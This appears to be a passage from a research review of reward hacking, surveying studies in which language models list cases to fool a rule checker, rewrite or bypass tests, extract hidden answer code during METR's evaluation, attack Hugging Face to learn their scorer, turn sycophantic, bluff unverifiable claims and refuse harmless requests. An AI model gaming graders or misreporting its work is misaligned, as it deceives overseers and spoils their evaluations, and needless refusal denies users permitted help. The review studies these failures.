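These totals need careful interpretation, partly because the number of exploits varied widely between models. At the harder levels, GPT-5-nano, a small model, produced 331 of the exploits, and the full GPT-5 produced only 4. Extra reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini find real rules. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, it solved 8 per cent at low effort and 44 per cent at high effort. More reasoning seems to have made the model better both at solving the puzzles and at exploiting the checker.

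Helff and colleagues found no exploits in models trained without verifiable rewards, such as GPT-4o, and conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with them. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two OLMo-3 models trained with verifiable rewards produced no exploits either. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13.

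Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these puzzles for about 500 steps, changing only the check that determined the reward. The first copy was rewarded using the original check. Its scores on that check and on the check with renaming rose together until about step 250, then diverged, ending about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. The second copy was rewarded using the check with renaming, and its two scores stayed nearly equal.

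This is strong evidence that the flawed reward caused the listing in that model. However, the experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to mathematical or causal reasoning.

The experiment also helps with the reply about finite checks. Within a single puzzle, the rule and the list fit the examples equally well, as they would for a classifier. But more training data of the same kind would not have corrected the model, because the original checker would have accepted a list on every further puzzle too. The model was corrected only when the checker was changed. The prompt asked for the underlying pattern, but this request did not affect the reward.

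Some lists were harder to recognise. GPT-5 once gave a rule that a train goes east if it has any one of a series of named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that optimisation may favour concealing an exploit. A less worrying explanation is that GPT-5 phrased its list as a rule because the prompt asked for one.

The pattern also appears outside logic puzzles. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training models with imperfect rewards created new failures, such as refusing harmless requests or giving the same high-scoring template whatever the input. The effect shrank as the reward improved.

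### How much exploitation affects current agents

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but found so much cheating that it could not get a reliable result. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

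| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect the rate.

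The evaluation shows that a leading agent often exploits graders, but not why it does so. Training may have rewarded similar exploits, or the model may have worked out from its instructions that a high score was what mattered. A comparison in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation, though it covers only one pair of models. On one test of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward in 0.6 per cent of cases, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent.

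METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their scorer worked rather than by stealing answer keys. If so, they were trying to pass the evaluation, which sounds more like pursuing an outcome than following a fixed habit. But they still expected a score, so the incident cannot show what such agents would pursue without a score.

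### Spread to new tasks

An exploit that appears only where training rewarded it could be a narrow trick. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether exploits spread beyond the setting where training rewarded them. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then submit a solution file and a file that tested it. The reward came from running the submitted test, so a model could earn it by solving the problem, changing the target to something easier, or rewriting the test so that it always passed.

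Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2 per cent of which cheated. After this, several models that had not cheated before learned to exploit the test, and one with 7 billion parameters eventually did so more than 96 per cent of the time. This fits the claim that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour a model already tries.

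Which exploit a model used also depended on its starting point. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without the examples changed the target. The flawed reward made both loopholes worthwhile, but their availability to each model may have affected which one it used.

Khalifa and colleagues next gave the trained models HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, with some tests visible and others hidden. They used another model to judge how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests had done so by cheating. In one model, this share rose from 4 per cent before any of this training to 41 per cent after it, and in another from 3 to 38 per cent. Fine-tuning accounts for some of the increase. In a third model, the share was still 3 per cent after fine-tuning and reached 17 per cent only after reinforcement learning.

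On HumanEval, the models copied expected answers from the visible tests into their code instead of rewriting the tests. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. The change of technique supports the view that they learned something broader than a memorised trick, but this could still be a fairly narrow habit of writing whatever makes a visible test pass.

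That explanation is harder to apply to the results in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026). Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. Training a model to be sycophantic raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. Sycophancy does not involve visible tests, so what spread between the tasks must have been more general than a response to such tests.

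The best-known study of such spread is *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, who built a data set mostly from deliberate examples of reward hacking. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, training on such low-stakes examples led models to exploit new environments and sometimes to misbehave more widely, much as in emergent misalignment. Because the models learned from demonstrations, the result shows how exploitation generalises once a model has learned it, but is weaker evidence about what a model would learn from a flawed reward.

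Training a model to have a good character first does not seem to be enough to stop it from learning to exploit a flawed reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that models with such training still learned to exploit coding tasks, and also exploited tasks held out from training. A well-chosen persona may therefore not persist through later reinforcement learning, at least when acting against it is rewarded.

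### Whether exploitation outlasts the reward

An agent that valued passing tests for its own sake would keep looking for ways to cheat after cheating no longer gave it an advantage, even when honest work was easier. The experiments on spread do not test this, because cheating remained possible. On HumanEval, the models could see some of the expected answers. Some of the coding tasks in *It's Just a Small Weapon* had tests that contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour continues once someone closes the loophole.

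*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) calls hacking "addictive" after a test in which models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could find the hidden solution. Once a model had cheated in one game, it almost always cheated again. But the models retained information from earlier games and the loophole stayed open, so a model that had found the solution once could find it again. The test did not change the models' parameters.

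Two experiments that reduced the reward for cheating suggest that exploitation depends largely on how much it is rewarded, at least in small models. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward whenever they detected cheating during training. With a large enough reduction, the rate of cheating on HumanEval was 15 per cent instead of 38, and true performance on the number puzzles continued to improve. Cheating still received some reward, so the remaining 15 per cent is not clear evidence that models keep cheating without one.

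Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used the same number puzzles and added a second network that learned to distinguish the model's solutions from demonstrations, most of which were honest. They multiplied the test result by this network's estimate of how likely the solution was to be a demonstration, and used the product as the reward. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, then fell to a final rate of 1 per cent. Damani and colleagues suggest that the second network learned to recognise the exploit once it became common, so the exploit no longer earned a high reward. When they instead penalised the model for moving away from the starting model, cheating stayed above 96 per cent at every penalty strength they tried. Staying close to a model's original behaviour may therefore offer little protection when the reward favours an exploit that the starting model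 already uses occasionally.

The cheating in that run lasted only a short time before the reward changed, and an exploit with a longer history might be harder to remove. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a reason why earlier training can matter. They study rewards that pay for a claim that no test can confirm. A model that examines a program can call it faulty and supply an input on which it fails, which a test can confirm. It can also call the program correct, but tests can show only that a program is wrong, never that it is right. Suppose the reward pays b for "correct" and r for a working counterexample, and the model's counterexamples work with probability p. On a faulty program, the honest answer then pays more on average when

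p · r / b > 1

For example, if r is 1, b is 0.8 and p is 0.7, the false claim earns 0.8 and the honest attempt earns 0.7. Training will then tend to teach the model to make the false claim, unless its counterexamples improve quickly enough for the honest attempt to earn more. The full theory adds a term for correct programs, since rewarding the model for saying "correct" about those also encourages it to say so about other programs.

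In a similar task with logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model by rewarding only answers with valid proofs, then switched to rewarding bluffing. The model stayed at least 67 per cent honest in three runs. When they rewarded bluffing from the start, honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent, and was at most 47 per cent after 160 steps.

The model's greater skill can explain this result without assuming that it had acquired honesty as a lasting goal. The first stage had raised its success rate on honest attempts from 66 to 77 per cent. This raised p · r / b under the second reward from 0.92 to about 1.07, so honesty now had a higher expected reward than bluffing there too. Similarly, an agent that has become good at finding loopholes may keep using them under a stricter grader because they still earn enough reward, and its behaviour would look much like pursuit of a goal.

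Exploitation does not always require a flawed reward. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal and co-authors prompted a model to cheat on coding problems, kept only the solutions that did not cheat, and trained models on these without that prompt. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before, cheated less, but still more than after standard training. Half of the reasoning in the training examples mentioned a test case, and about a third included a stated intention to pass the tests. The models may have learned to think about the tests from this reasoning, even though the final answers were all honest, but the researchers had not tried training on the answers alone. When an agent exploits a grader, we therefore cannot tell from its behaviour whether a faulty reward taught it to do so.
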